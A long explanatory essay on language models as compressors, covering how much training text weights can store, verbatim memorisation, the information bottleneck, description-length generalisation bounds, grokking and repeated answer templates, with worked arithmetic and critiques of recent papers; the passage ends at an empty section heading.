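Meta's Llama 3 comes in a version with 8 billion parameters, which trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, near the top of the range, its capacity would be:

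8 billion × 3.6 = 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes

28.8 billion bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.002 bits per token

Morris and colleagues estimate the training text at about 7 terabytes, which looks like a mistake. At roughly four bytes per token, 15 trillion tokens come to about 60 terabytes. That is nearly 17,000 times the model's capacity, whereas lossy compression with JPEG XL typically makes images 20 to 50 times smaller.

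Text is very compressible, so it contains much less information than its uncompressed size suggests. In Adler and Tang's tests, Llama 3.1 compressed Wikipedia text to 7.8% of its size, or about 2.5 bits per token. If the rest of the training text compressed equally well, a lossless copy of it would take about 4.7 terabytes. That is still 1,300 times the capacity of the weights, so Chiang is right that they cannot be a complete copy of the web.

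At 0.002 bits per token, a typical passage should leave almost no trace. Morris and colleagues tested this through membership inference, which uses a model's loss on a passage to tell whether the passage was in its training text. They fitted a formula to results from small networks and used it to predict results for networks with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The predictions were close where the task was very easy or nearly impossible, and up to 9 points off in between. According to the formula, the method does no better than chance once a model has trained on at least 100 tokens per parameter, and Llama 3 trained on almost 1,900.

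An average doesn't show how the bits are distributed, though. A novel of 100,000 tokens at 2.5 bits each contains 250,000 bits, so the 28.8 billion bits available could in principle hold more than 100,000 such novels word for word, if the model stored nothing else.

### Common patterns before rare facts

Training rewards a model for storing whatever most shortens the code for its training text. A birth date takes about 16 bits to store and saves up to 16 bits each time it occurs, so storing one that occurs a thousand times can save about 16,000 bits, but storing one that occurs only once gains nothing. English word order matters in almost every line of English text, so it is worth learning long before any birth date.

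*Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a mathematical model in which each sentence expresses a fact using some syntax. The number of syntax rules is limited, but the number of facts keeps growing, and a few facts account for most of the mentions. The model generates facts with the Chinese restaurant process, in which customers enter one at a time and either start a new table or join an existing one, preferring crowded tables. Each table represents a fact, and each customer represents a mention of it.

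For the best possible learner, they prove that the average excess loss, meaning the loss above the entropy of the text, shrinks with the number of sentences N at least as fast as

A / N^(1−α) + B / N

up to logarithmic factors. The first term is the cost of facts not yet known and the second is the cost of syntax not yet known. A and B are constants, and α lies between 0 and 1, with higher values when new facts keep appearing. With α = 0.5, a hundred times more text reduces the syntax term a hundredfold but the knowledge term only tenfold. Most of what remains to be learned late in training is therefore knowledge.

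A second result deals with limited space. Suppose a model has a capacity of C bits and distributes them among the facts in the best possible way. The fact that ranks k-th in frequency then contributes an excess loss in proportion to

the smaller of k^(−1/α) and C^(−1/α)

For facts ranked well beyond C, the first expression is smaller. It is proportional to how often the fact is mentioned, so the model incurs nearly the full loss at every mention and has in effect stored nothing about the fact. Common facts get enough bits that each adds about the same amount to the total loss.

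Pan and colleagues checked these predictions on biographies like those of Allen-Zhu and Li, except that some people appeared far more often than others. In the first training steps, the loss fell for everyone as the networks learned how biographies are written. It then fell fastest for the people who appeared most often, and only later for the rest. Each network failed to learn facts that appeared less often than a threshold frequency, even after training long enough to see them many times. Larger networks had lower thresholds. When everyone appeared equally often, the loss hardly changed with network size until a critical size, where it dropped sharply.

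These experiments support the order of learning, but they don't give frequency thresholds for commercial models. The text was artificial, and the capacity theorem assumes perfect allocation of bits, which no training algorithm guarantees. Allen-Zhu and Li found a case of clearly poor allocation. When they mixed useful biographies with seven times as many tokens of worthless text, networks retained 20 times less of the useful knowledge, even though each useful fact still appeared 100 times in training. Putting a marker such as a website's name in front of the useful text reduced the loss to a factor of two. So whether a network retains a fact depends on the surrounding data as well as on how often the fact appears.

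### Passages that survive word for word

According to Nguyen and colleagues, who cite earlier studies, commercial models can reproduce much of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* word for word, with almost none of the text supplied in the prompt. General patterns of English don't determine the thousands of choices in a novel, so good prediction alone can't explain this. The finding contradicts Chiang's claim that only an approximation of the text remains, at least for one famous book.

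Storing this novel is consistent with the arithmetic of capacity, because a novel takes up such a small share of it. Repetition probably explains why the weights keep this novel but not most web pages. Nguyen and colleagues report that memorisation increases with model size and with the number of copies of a passage in the training text. People quote and copy a famous book all over the web, and storing a passage that has many copies saves more code length than it uses, as it does for a common fact.

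Morris and colleagues trained networks on web text with every duplicate 64-token sequence removed, then gave the networks the first half of a sequence to see whether they would produce the second half. With very small training sets, the networks completed every sequence. As the training sets grew, the success rate fell until it nearly matched the rate for text the networks had never trained on. At that point, the successful completions were evidence of good prediction rather than memory. Because the finding is about text without duplicates, it gives no reason to think that models can't recite repeated text such as *Harry Potter*.

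Language models may not always need repetition to memorise text. In their main experiment, Nguyen and colleagues trained small networks on 100,000 random strings, some of which occurred far more often than others, and replaced all the strings with new ones partway through. The networks learned the second set much faster than the first. The largest single-layer network, which had 57 million parameters, memorised some of the new strings after one exposure. Because the strings were random, the network could not have been using patterns common to both sets, so it had apparently become better at memorising in general. The experiment doesn't show whether commercial models also retain passages of ordinary text after a single exposure.

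The same experiment shows that weights can lose information through later training as well as through lack of space. By the end of training, the networks could no longer reproduce the first set of strings. Nguyen and colleagues then built a hybrid from two versions of one network. It took its attention layers, which carry information between positions in the text, from the end of training, and its feedforward layers, which process each position separately, from just before the switch. With no further training, the hybrid did better than chance on the first set, so the feedforward layers must have held much of what the network had memorised. Other layers may be able to hold such information too, because Allen-Zhu and Li found that networks without any feedforward layers still stored nearly 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures.

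A model that can recite a passage can't necessarily answer questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li cite their earlier work on networks trained on one fixed biography per person. Those networks could reproduce the biographies word for word, but even after further training on questions and answers, they could hardly ever answer questions like "What is Anya Forger's birthday?" Networks trained on many differently worded biographies of each person could answer them. They had learned to link a name and an attribute to a value, however the text was worded.

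### What a model discards from its input

The evidence so far concerns the weights. A separate body of research asks what a model discards from the text it is currently processing. Much of it relies on the information bottleneck, a method that Tishby and colleagues introduced in 2000. Let X be the input, Z the model's internal states and Y the output that it has to predict. The aim is to choose Z so as to minimise

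I(X; Z) − β × I(Y; Z)

where I is mutual information. In words, the internal states should keep as little as possible about the input while keeping what helps to predict the output. The number β sets how much a bit of useful information is worth. When β is close to zero, the best choice is to discard everything. When β is very large, the best choice is to keep everything useful.

The earlier program, which receives ten flips of a fair coin and reports whether heads outnumber tails, gives an answer with an entropy of 0.96 bits.

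- If the program keeps all ten flips in order, it holds 10 bits about the input, of which 0.96 are useful.
- If it keeps only the number of heads, it holds 2.7 bits, of which 0.96 are useful.
- If it keeps only the answer, it holds 0.96 bits, all useful.

The last option can't be improved on, because no representation can contain more information about the answer than about the flips themselves.

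In 2015 Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed that neural networks approach this ideal in two phases. In the fitting phase, the internal states gain information about the output. In the compression phase, they lose irrelevant information about the input, which was supposed to explain why networks generalise well. Two years later Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported both phases in small networks that recognised handwritten digits.

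In 2019 Saxe and colleagues disputed that the compression phase was a general feature of learning. They showed that it could result from the kind of non-linear function a network applies to its internal values. Goldfeld and colleagues found in the same year that a network doesn't necessarily need compression to generalise.

### Does training compress the internal states?

In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) looked for the two phases in language models. They first needed a practical way to estimate the entropy of a model's internal states. These states are long lists of finely graded numbers, and almost no two are identical, so any estimate depends on how one groups similar states. Earlier methods would have needed far too much memory or computing time for a large model.

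Conklin and colleagues treat each internal state as an arrow and ignore its length. They pick 100 directions at random and divide each arrow among them, giving larger shares to the directions closest to it. The average of these shares over a large sample of text is a probability distribution over the 100 directions, whose entropy measures how varied the states are. They average this entropy over all the model's layers and scale it to lie between 0 and 1. They then repeat the calculation for each possible input, using only the states it produces. If the states for the word "cat" are much less varied than states in general, the states contain a lot of information about whether the word is "cat". The estimate of I(X; Z) is the overall entropy minus the average entropy for a given input. The same calculation can use following or preferred text instead of the input.

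The entropy figure is meant only for comparisons on the same text, not as a measure of the true entropy. Using 50 directions instead of 100 changed the numbers but not the overall pattern.

Conklin and colleagues mainly tested OLMo2 7B, a model whose developers published copies saved at many points during pretraining. They ran these copies on 10,000 samples of web text. Early in training, the model's internal states gained information about the text that followed. Once the loss began to level off, the states gradually lost information about the current token while keeping most of the information about what came next. When the researchers considered longer stretches of text, both kinds of information fell in this second phase. They suggest this is because the preceding and following stretches of a text are so alike that a model can't compress one without compressing the other.

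The version with 32 billion parameters behaved similarly, but the version with 1 billion completed the fitting phase, then wavered and drifted slowly away from the ideal. SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters from another developer, also failed to get close to the ideal. Size alone doesn't explain these results. Pythia 1.4B, which trained on less than a tenth as much text as the smallest OLMo2, went through both phases, while the larger Pythia 6.9B was still in the fitting phase when its training ended. Conklin and colleagues think the size a model needs may depend on how much data it has to compress.

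The paper also compares measurements of 47 publicly available models from six families with each model's average score on six benchmarks, which cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions. Its most prominent correlation, 0.76, is between the benchmark average and preference information, which is how much information the internal states contain about whether human raters preferred or rejected a response. This is easy to misread as a correlation between compression and ability. The preferred responses were often more correct or relevant, so a model that distinguishes good answers from bad ones should do well on both measures.

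The benchmark average had a correlation of 0.52 with compression, measured as the ratio of information about the output to information about the input, I(Y; Z) / I(X; Z). This ratio is about 0.1, 0.35 and 1 for the three options in the coin example. The correlation was −0.38 for information about the input alone and only 0.08 for information about the output alone. The ratio didn't predict how well models followed precise instructions. The 47 models also came from only six families, so many of them are closely related.

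Two simplifications limit what the ratio can show. First, language models use hundreds or thousands of preceding tokens, but the estimates cover stretches of at most four, because longer sequences occur too rarely to measure. Second, the ideal that the models approach is a simplified limit. Conklin and colleagues use the rule from the coin example, that the states can't hold more information about the output than about the input. The true limit for a given text may be stricter, so a ratio below 1 could already be the best achievable. They could calculate the true limit only for vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens. The four-token estimates are also noisy, and some appear to exceed the simplified limit, which is impossible and must come from estimation error.

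*Learning is Forgetting* presents these results as evidence that training is lossy compression of the training data. But it measures how much a model's internal states reveal about the text it is currently processing, not how much of the training text its weights keep. The results support the more limited claim that larger models learn during training to drop some of the information about the current token that doesn't help predict what follows.

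## Does a short description explain why models generalise?

Compression might help a model deal with new text by dropping useless detail. An older argument is that if a rule the model learns shortens the description of some data, it captures structure that may also hold for unseen data. Ray Solomonoff and Andrey Kolmogorov developed this idea mathematically in the 1960s. In 1978 Jorma Rissanen turned it into a practical method, the minimum description length principle.

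### A table of sums and a program that adds

Suppose you want to send someone the answers to all the sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99, in a fixed order. There are 10,000 answers, none above 198, so a table with 8 bits per answer takes 80,000 bits. A program that goes through the pairs and adds them might take 100 characters, or 800 bits. The program is a hundred times shorter, and with different inputs it can also compute 357 + 268, which isn't in the table. A regularity that a model learns about how to respond is useful in the same way, because it covers requests that the training text doesn't contain.

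Sending the program instead of the table saves bits only if there are enough sums. For 50 sums, the table takes 400 bits, which is shorter than the program. The program becomes the shorter of the two at 100 sums.

Real data also contain errors and accidents, which no rule predicts. A two-part code deals with them by stating a model first and then the data with the model's help:

description length = L(model) − log₂ p(data | model)

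L(model) is the number of bits needed to state the model, and the rest is the code length of the data under the model's predictions. Rissanen's principle is to choose the model with the smallest total. The earlier example of 2 gigabytes of weights plus 4.9 gigabytes of encoded text was a two-part code.

Suppose 100 of the 10,000 answers are misprinted. The sender can add a list of exceptions to the program, using 14 bits for each misprint's position and 8 bits for the wrong answer. The list takes 2,200 bits, which brings the total to 3,000, still far below 80,000. Building the misprints into the program as extra rules would save nothing, because the rules would be about as long as the list. If all 10,000 answers were random numbers, no description would be much shorter than the table.

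### The shortest program

The addition program shows that the table's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints it, is at most 800 bits. A shorter program might exist, and running every shorter program wouldn't rule that out, because some programs run forever and no general method can identify them all. Any actual compressor therefore gives only an upper limit on Kolmogorov complexity.

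In 1964, Solomonoff proposed making predictions with all programs instead of only the shortest. Each program of k bits gets a weight of 2^(−k). Programs whose output contradicts the data are dropped, and the predictions of the rest are combined according to their weights. After the digits 0101010101, a short program that repeats "01" forever predicts 0. Another program prints the same ten digits and then a 1, but it needs an extra instruction for the exception. If that instruction takes 20 bits, the program's weight is about a million times smaller. Nobody can carry out this procedure because it would require running every possible program, but researchers still use its weights in guarantees about neural networks.

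### The Occam bound

A rule can fit its training data by luck. A rule that guesses at random has one chance in 1,024 of answering ten yes-or-no questions correctly. Among 1,024 such rules, at least one will probably do so. Short descriptions are few: if no description is the beginning of another, at most 2^k of them have k bits or fewer. A short rule that fits a lot of data is therefore less likely to fit by luck than a long rule that fits the same data.

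The Occam bound makes this precise. With probability at least 1 − d,

true error ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / (2m))

where the errors are fractions of wrong answers, L is the length of the model's description in bits, and m is the number of independent training examples. For a single rule chosen in advance, the probability that its training error is lower than its true error by more than g is at most e^(−2mg²). There are at most 2^L rules with descriptions of L bits, so the probability that any of them is this misleading is at most 2^L × e^(−2mg²). Setting this equal to d and solving for g gives the square root.

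For a model of 1 million bits, 100 million examples and d = 0.05, the square root is

√((693,000 + 3) / 200,000,000) ≈ 0.059

A model with a training error of 10% would then have a true error of at most about 16%. The choice of d hardly matters here because it contributes only the 3.

Commercial language models are much larger. For a model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each, L is 128 billion, and the square root is about 21. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound rules out no possible error rate, and researchers call it vacuous.

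More examples would shrink the gap. It would fall to about 0.054 if each of the 15 trillion tokens in Llama 3's training text counted as an independent example. But each token depends on those before it, and whole documents are closer to independent. At roughly 1,000 tokens each, there would be 15 billion documents, and the gap would be 1.7, which is vacuous again.

### Compressing models to get a useful bound

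The other option is to reduce L. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) did this for networks that classify photographs, but describes its bounds as "far from tight". For a network with 90% accuracy on its training images and 70% on new ones, it estimates that a sharp bound would require compressing the network to 30 kilobytes, about a tenth of the size achieved. With the 1.28 million training images in ImageNet, the Occam bound on such a network's error would be about 36%, close to the true 30%.

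Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) gave the first informative bounds for language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. One problem was that the Occam bound requires an upper limit on the loss, but a model's loss on a token has none, since the model may give the right token a probability close to zero. They solved this by mixing the model's predictions with a small share of uniform guessing, so that every token keeps some minimum probability.

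The other problem was size. They trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, starting from random values that anyone can regenerate from a short seed. Training adjusted only a much smaller set of numbers, which a fixed random recipe expanded into changes to the whole network. L included only this smaller set, rounded and arithmetically coded, and a few settings. The results are in bits per token.

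| | Bound on the loss | Measured loss on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed model | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| Ordinary GPT-2 | 70.76 | 4.35 |
| Guessing at random | 15.62 | 15.62 |

The compressed model's bound is below the level of guessing, so it provably learned something that holds for new documents. But it learned very little. The bound on its rate of wrong top guesses is 96.41%, against 99.99% for random guessing, and it often writes ungrammatical text. Lotfi and colleagues also compressed models with up to 849 million parameters and found better bounds on the loss, between 11.95 and 12.10. They take this as evidence that larger models don't just repeat their training text. The differences are small, however, and the bounds on wrong guesses didn't improve consistently with size.

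Many related results use PAC-Bayes bounds, which apply to a distribution over models instead of a single model. Researchers fix one distribution over the possible weights before seeing the data. After training they choose another, for example the trained weights plus random noise. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two replaces L. If the noise barely affects the predictions, the last digits of the weights don't matter, and the bound doesn't count them. The Occam bound is essentially the special case where the second distribution puts all its probability on one model.

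In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) counted tokens instead of documents as examples, without assuming that tokens are independent. This gave them so many more examples that they could obtain informative bounds without extreme compression. The bounds hold for models as large as Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, with each parameter rounded to between 2 and 4 bits, and these models still write good text. In return, the guarantee covers only new continuations of contexts from the training text, not new contexts. This still tests more than recall, because many contexts, such as the start of a sentence, can continue in many ways. They also report that as they compressed models further, the ability to recall memorised facts deteriorated faster than the ability to recognise patterns.

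### Why larger models can have better bounds

Larger models predict new text better in practice, even though a bound that grows with the number of parameters seems to favour small ones. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) addresses this for models with about 20 training tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. At this ratio, a larger model is trained on proportionally more data, so the number of parameters per token stays the same. Two other terms in the bound, the variation in loss from token to token and the error from rounding the parameters, shrink as models grow.

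They also improved the formula for the bound. Let C be the bits in the model's description per training token, multiplied by ln 2. Earlier bounds grew with the square root of C, while the main term in theirs grows with C. With 3 bits per parameter and 20 tokens per parameter, C is about 0.1, and its square root is about three times larger. For a typical model, they estimate a generalisation gap of at most 1.8 nats (2.6 bits) per token, on top of a training loss of about 2.9 bits. This guarantees a loss of at most 5.5 bits per token, compared with 15.6 bits for random guessing. The bound is still very loose, because the actual gap is tiny when a model trains on each text only about once.

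The size of the rounded weights is still a crude measure of complexity, because every parameter takes up bits however little the network has learned. In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) encode the training process instead of the weights. Prequential coding does this too, but its code also includes the bits needed to encode every unpredictable word in the training text.

Their method uses two models, a teacher that trains on real text and a student that trains on text it generates itself. At each step, the student generates a series of candidate batches using random numbers that the receiver can reproduce. The teacher selects one so that the selected batches have the same distribution as the teacher's output. The sender transmits only the selected candidate's position in the series, which takes roughly 3 bits if the teacher accepts about one candidate in eight. The receiver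 regenerates that candidate, trains an identical student on it and continues. When the student already predicts as well as the teacher, the messages need almost no bits, however unpredictable the text is. The total description length is roughly the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences between teacher and student over training.

Qiu and colleagues found that this description takes around 1 bit per parameter for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and less per parameter as models grow. Larger models needed shorter descriptions than smaller ones to reach the same loss. With these lengths in the formula, models with around a billion parameters got better bounds than they would from rounding to 4 bits, even assuming that rounding did no damage. When a model was trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, its training loss kept falling, but its description grew faster, and the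 bound was best after about one pass.

The description applies to the student, which only approximates a normally trained model. Encoding would also take far too long, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with the divergence. Qiu and colleagues therefore calculated the lengths without encoding a model. Still, the results show that a model's number of parameters is a poor measure of its complexity.

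### Prequential regret

A simpler measure comes directly from the loss curve. In the invented training run described earlier, the prequential code was 5 billion bits longer than the finished model's encoding of the same text. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, call the difference prequential regret:

regret = prequential code length − code length under the finished model

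For the thousand coin flips, the regret is about 5 bits, which are the extra bits needed to learn one number. Researchers often use regret to estimate the length of a trained model's description, but nobody can decode a model from it. Qiu and colleagues call this estimate a non-rigorous heuristic.

Yang, Shi and colleagues prove that, under one condition, the average regret is at least as large as the description length of the trained weights. The length refers to a particular code, which gives short descriptions to weights that the training procedure would often produce from the same inputs with freshly drawn labels. (A label is the right answer for a training example.)

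The condition requires the trained model to give the actual training labels at least as high a probability as someone would if they knew the final weights, the inputs and the full training procedure. This holds if the model fits its training labels almost perfectly and many other sets of labels would have led to the same weights. It fails if the model fits badly, or if someone could infer the labels almost exactly from the weights. Nobody can check the condition directly for a real network. It is also hard to meet, because changing even one label will usually change the trained weights slightly.

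The paper also derives a bound on test error, but it is too weak to be useful. The bound counts the information needed to state which examples went into the training set and which into the test set. Four examples, for instance, can be split into two for training and two for testing in six ways. If a rule gets two of the four wrong, a random split puts both mistakes in the test set one time in six. The bound excludes only outcomes whose probability is well below one in six, so it can't exclude this one. The same holds for any number of examples, so the bound always allows an error rate of 100% on the test set.

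The experiments are more informative. Yang, Shi and colleagues trained 540 networks of varying depth and training settings on CIFAR-10 and 99 on CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 categories. Networks with more regret had a larger generalisation gap, which is the difference between performance on training images and on new ones. On CIFAR-10, the Pearson correlation between regret and the gap was 0.92, whether they measured the gap in loss or in wrong answers. An existing estimate of how much information the weights hold about the training set had correlations of only 0.25 and 0.08. Regret's rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the networks, were lower, at 0.88 (Spearman) and 0.68 (Kendall) for the gap in loss. The paper also reports Pearson correlations above 0.9 for CIFAR-100.

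This agreement follows partly from the definitions. Each batch in a prequential code contains images that the network hasn't trained on yet, so the regret per image is the average loss on new images over the course of training, minus the final training loss. The generalisation gap in loss is the final loss on new images, minus the final training loss. These quantities are so similar that they should rise and fall together. The correlation shows that regret is a good measure of the gap, and regret is convenient because it needs no separate test set. But the correlation doesn't show that short descriptions cause good generalisation. The experiments also leave out language models, which usually don't meet the theorem's requirement that a model fit its training data almost perfectly.

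### When memorising comes first

Sometimes a network fits its training examples long before it succeeds on new ones. Researchers call this delayed success grokking, and it looks like a switch from a memorised table of answers to a program that computes them. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* examines which networks go through this delay. The task is division in clock arithmetic, where counting returns to 0 on reaching a prime p. With p = 7, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 5 × 2 = 10, which is 3 more than 7.

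For p = 113 there are 12,656 possible problems. Half of them were used for training, and listing their answers takes about 43,000 bits. The study measured a capacity of 0.78 bits per parameter with random labels, and at that rate a network would need about 55,000 parameters to store the list. For several primes, including 113, the smallest networks that solved almost all the problems, both in the training data and outside it, had slightly fewer parameters than the list would require. This suggests that they had learned something more compact than the list.

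Networks with somewhat more capacity than they needed to store the list still solved new problems as soon as they solved the training problems. Grokking began only in larger networks. The researchers measured how long each network took to memorise an equal amount of random data and how long it took to learn division well enough to solve new problems. Small networks learned division faster than they memorised the random data. As networks grew, memorising sped up more than learning division did, and consistent grokking began near the size where memorising became faster.

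The predicted and observed sizes for ten primes were in almost the same order (rank correlation 0.988), but the predictions were typically about 48% too high. Formulas fitted to the results also predicted that no network of any size would consistently grok for primes above about 168. The researchers found five exceptions just above that limit, but none for the three largest primes they tried.

These results count against the idea that training simply picks the shortest description. A network that memorises first starts with a long description and only later finds a shorter one. The study cites earlier work that attributes this switch to weight decay, a common training setting that steadily shrinks the weights. A general rule can use smaller weights to make the same predictions as a memorised list, so weight decay favours the rule. This is a preference for simplicity, but in the sense of smaller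 weights rather than fewer bits. The study didn't measure the shortest description of the division rule, and its networks were tiny compared with commercial language models.

### Random labels

The size and design of a network can't explain generalisation by themselves. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues found that deep networks can fit training data with random labels. A network trained this way learns nothing that applies to new examples, yet the same design generalises well when the labels are real.

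Supporters of the compression account reply that the Occam bound charges for the description of the model that training found, not for everything the network could have learned. Random labels in ten categories contain 3.32 bits each. A model that has memorised m of them needs a description of about 3.32 × m bits, so the gap in the bound is

√(3.32 × m × ln 2 / (2m)) ≈ 1.07

The number of labels, m, cancels out, so the bound is vacuous for a model that has merely memorised random labels, however many there are. With only two categories, the bound on the gap is 0.59, which is higher than the 0.5 error rate from guessing.

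In their 2023 paper, Lotfi and colleagues tested a milder kind of disorder by shuffling the tokens within each training sequence, which keeps a text's vocabulary but destroys its word order. The bounds became worse, and the bound on how often the model's top guess is wrong became vacuous. So the length of a description depends on structure in the data, as the theory requires.

### A bound is not a cause

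A more serious difficulty is that, in the table of GPT-2 results, the ordinary model predicts new text much better than the compressed one, but only the compressed one has an informative bound. A short description can't explain why the ordinary model is good, because nobody had one for it. A bound only limits how bad a model can be, so a model without a good bound may still be excellent.

One reply is that the ordinary model does have a short description that the researchers failed to find. Later work lends this some support, because better methods have produced shorter descriptions of much larger and better models. But the reply is hard to refute because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so failing to find a short description never proves that there isn't one.

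Confirming that a model has a short description would not settle whether that is why it generalises. Training may favour simple rules, which then generalise because they are simple. Or it may favour rules that capture the real structure of language, which are compressible because language is. Lotfi and colleagues note that it is unclear how larger models become more compressible. The bounds show that a short description is enough for generalisation under their assumptions, but they don't explain why training finds models that have one.

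### Simple in which language?

The length of a description also depends on the language. The addition program is short partly because programming languages have a plus sign. Changing to another general-purpose language adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between the two. This hardly matters for very long data, but when two rules differ by only a few hundred bits, the choice of language can change which is shorter. It is even possible to design a language in which a particular 8-billion-parameter model has the description "0".

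The Occam bound holds for any language, as long as researchers choose it before seeing the training data. A bad choice makes the bound weaker but not false. No language can make every rule simple, because there are only so many short descriptions. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) add in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* that if a more general language lengthens each rule's description by at most some constant factor, the description-length part of the guarantee weakens by at most the same factor.

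They also point out a limit to this reply. Two languages can give similar guarantees but select different rules. Both rules fit the training data and do well on similar data, but they may disagree on all other data.

Suppose a learner has to recognise strings with some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s. The training data are all strings of up to four digits, of which only 01 and 0011 qualify. The rule "accept only 01 and 0011" fits these data, and it may well be shorter than a rule that counts and compares the digits. If it is, a learner that picks the shortest rule will choose it and wrongly reject 000111. The Occam bound still holds, because it applies only to new examples from the same source as the training data, and the rule makes no errors on strings of up to four digits.

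More varied training data can remove this shortcut. If the strings have up to 20 digits, ten of them qualify, and listing those takes 110 digits. If they have up to 200 digits, the list grows to 10,100 digits, while the counting rule stays the same length. The web is varied enough to make many such lists longer than the rules they would replace, which may be why a model can answer a question about Peru's capital when the wording is new to it. But a shortcut that works throughout the training text will still look like a good rule, and a short description doesn't ensure that the model will handle different kinds of input correctly.

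## Why do a model's answers reuse the same patterns?

When a model uses the same short rule to answer many prompts, its answers tend to look alike. Common examples are stock openings, numbered lists and polite refusals.

### One frame for many emails

Suppose a tenant asks a model to write to the landlord about a broken boiler and gets the email below. The parts specific to the request are in bold.

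> Dear **Ms Okafor**, I hope you are well. I am writing to let you know that **the boiler has stopped working**. Could you please **send someone to repair it**? Thank you for your help. Kind regards, **Sam**

A student who needs more time for an essay could get the same email with the bold words changed. Refusals often follow a template too: "I can't help with", the thing requested, "but I can", and a safer alternative.

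If many emails in a folder contain "I hope you are well", gzip would store the phrase once and point back to it wherever it recurs, much as a model uses one learned pattern to answer many prompts. The model's pattern is more flexible, because the model can also write "I hope you are both well" to two landlords.

The frame also adds very little to the code length. Count each word as one token, and suppose a model gives each of the 24 frame words a probability of 0.9 and each of the 13 bold words a probability of 1/256. The frame then takes 3.6 bits and the bold words take 104. The frame is about two thirds of the email but only 3% of its code length. (An encoder that also had the tenant's request would need fewer bits for the bold words, since the request mentions the boiler.)

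### Predictable words cost as much to compute

The frame takes few bits to encode, and it needs little storage for how often it is used, because a great many answers share the same weights. But it doesn't save computation. A standard language model runs its whole network for every token it writes, using roughly two arithmetic operations per weight. A model with 8 billion weights therefore uses about 16 billion operations to write "regards" after "Kind", as many as it uses for a less predictable word like "boiler".

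The three kinds of efficiency can come apart in other ways too:

| Output | Bits to encode | Storage in the weights | Computation per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame of a polite email | Few | Little for each use | Full |
| Famous poem, recited exactly | Few | Much, for one poem | Full |
| Random digits | Many | Almost none | Full |

If many prompts start with the same instructions, a server can save time by reusing the intermediate results for that beginning. A small model can also draft the next few tokens for the large model to check all at once. This speeds up predictable stretches, but the large model still has to process every token of the answer.

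### Storing the common answers

Magarshak (2026), in *Probabilistic Language Tries*, proposes having a model generate and save its most probable outputs before any users arrive. A probabilistic language trie is a tree of the possible beginnings of texts, in which each branch adds one token and carries that token's probability. A language model already implies such a tree, but recalculates the part it needs on every run. Under the proposal, requests with the shortest code lengths would get a saved answer. As code lengths increased, requests would get a saved answer with a correction that takes little compute, then an answer from a smaller or more coarsely rounded model, and only the most unusual would go to the full model.

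Magarshak offers theorems and calculations but no experiments. One calculation assumes a million possible requests that follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common request arrives half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. A thousand saved answers would then cover about half of all requests, and after about 1,900 requests they would have saved as much work as it took to prepare them.

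According to the main theorem, a store filled in advance does better, for a while, than one that waits to see which requests are common. This assumes that requests arrive independently, with exactly the probabilities the model gives them. Magarshak acknowledges that real requests come in bursts and change over time. The proof also overstates how long the advantage lasts, because it adds up the expected waits for each popular request to arrive, although these waits overlap. For ten requests that each make up 9% of traffic, the sum is 111 requests, but it takes only about 33 on average for all ten to arrive.

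The proposal also fits repeated requests better than repeated frames, because two outputs are close together in the tree only if they begin the same way. The emails from the tenant and the student differ from the second word on.

### Shrinking a chatbot's answers

Predictable phrasing makes model-written text easy to compress. In their April 2026 paper, Rinberg and colleagues tried the lossless topic adapters described earlier. They also tried lossy methods on answers from Claude Opus 4.5, a large Anthropic model. With these methods, the receiver gets a different text meant to serve the same purpose.

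| Method | What they compressed | Loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic coding with a topic adapter | Conversations with chatbots | Lossless | 0.09 |
| Arithmetic coding of one full solution | Answers to competition mathematics problems | Lossless | 0.073 |
| Most compressible of ten full solutions | The same | Lossy | 0.063 |
| Succinct rewrite | The same | Lossy | 0.039 |
| Most compressible of ten rewrites | The same | Lossy | 0.034 |
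| Ten yes-or-no answers | Answers to mathematics, science and coding problems | Lossy | 0.0006 to 0.0037 |

Opus had to rewrite each solution as briefly as possible while leaving enough to infer the correct answer. The rewrites were about a quarter as long as the originals but still took about half as many bits. Much of the text it cut was predictable wording such as "Step 1:" and "Therefore,", which, like the frame of the email, had taken few bits to encode.

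The last method is a version of the game Twenty Questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, attempts a problem and writes ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt. Opus answers them, and Haiku revises its solution. A receiver who runs an identical copy of Haiku can regenerate the questions, so the sender transmits only the ten answers, or 10 bits. A full answer from Opus averages between 164 and 1,083 tokens, depending on the problem set, and Rinberg and colleagues count each token as about 17 bits.

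This is compression in a very loose sense, because Haiku never gets Opus's text and often doesn't get a correct answer either. On problems that Opus had solved and Haiku had not, the exchange corrected between 7% and 72% of Haiku's answers, depending on the problem set. Opus had the correct answer for reference when it replied.

Much of the improvement came from Haiku's extra work. On school arithmetic problems, Haiku corrected 19% of its failures when it answered its own questions and 23% when Opus answered them. The best ratio, 0.0006, comes from the competition mathematics problems, but the ten bits had no clear benefit there, since Haiku corrected 11% of its failures by itself and 7% with help from Opus.

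### Using gzip to measure repetition

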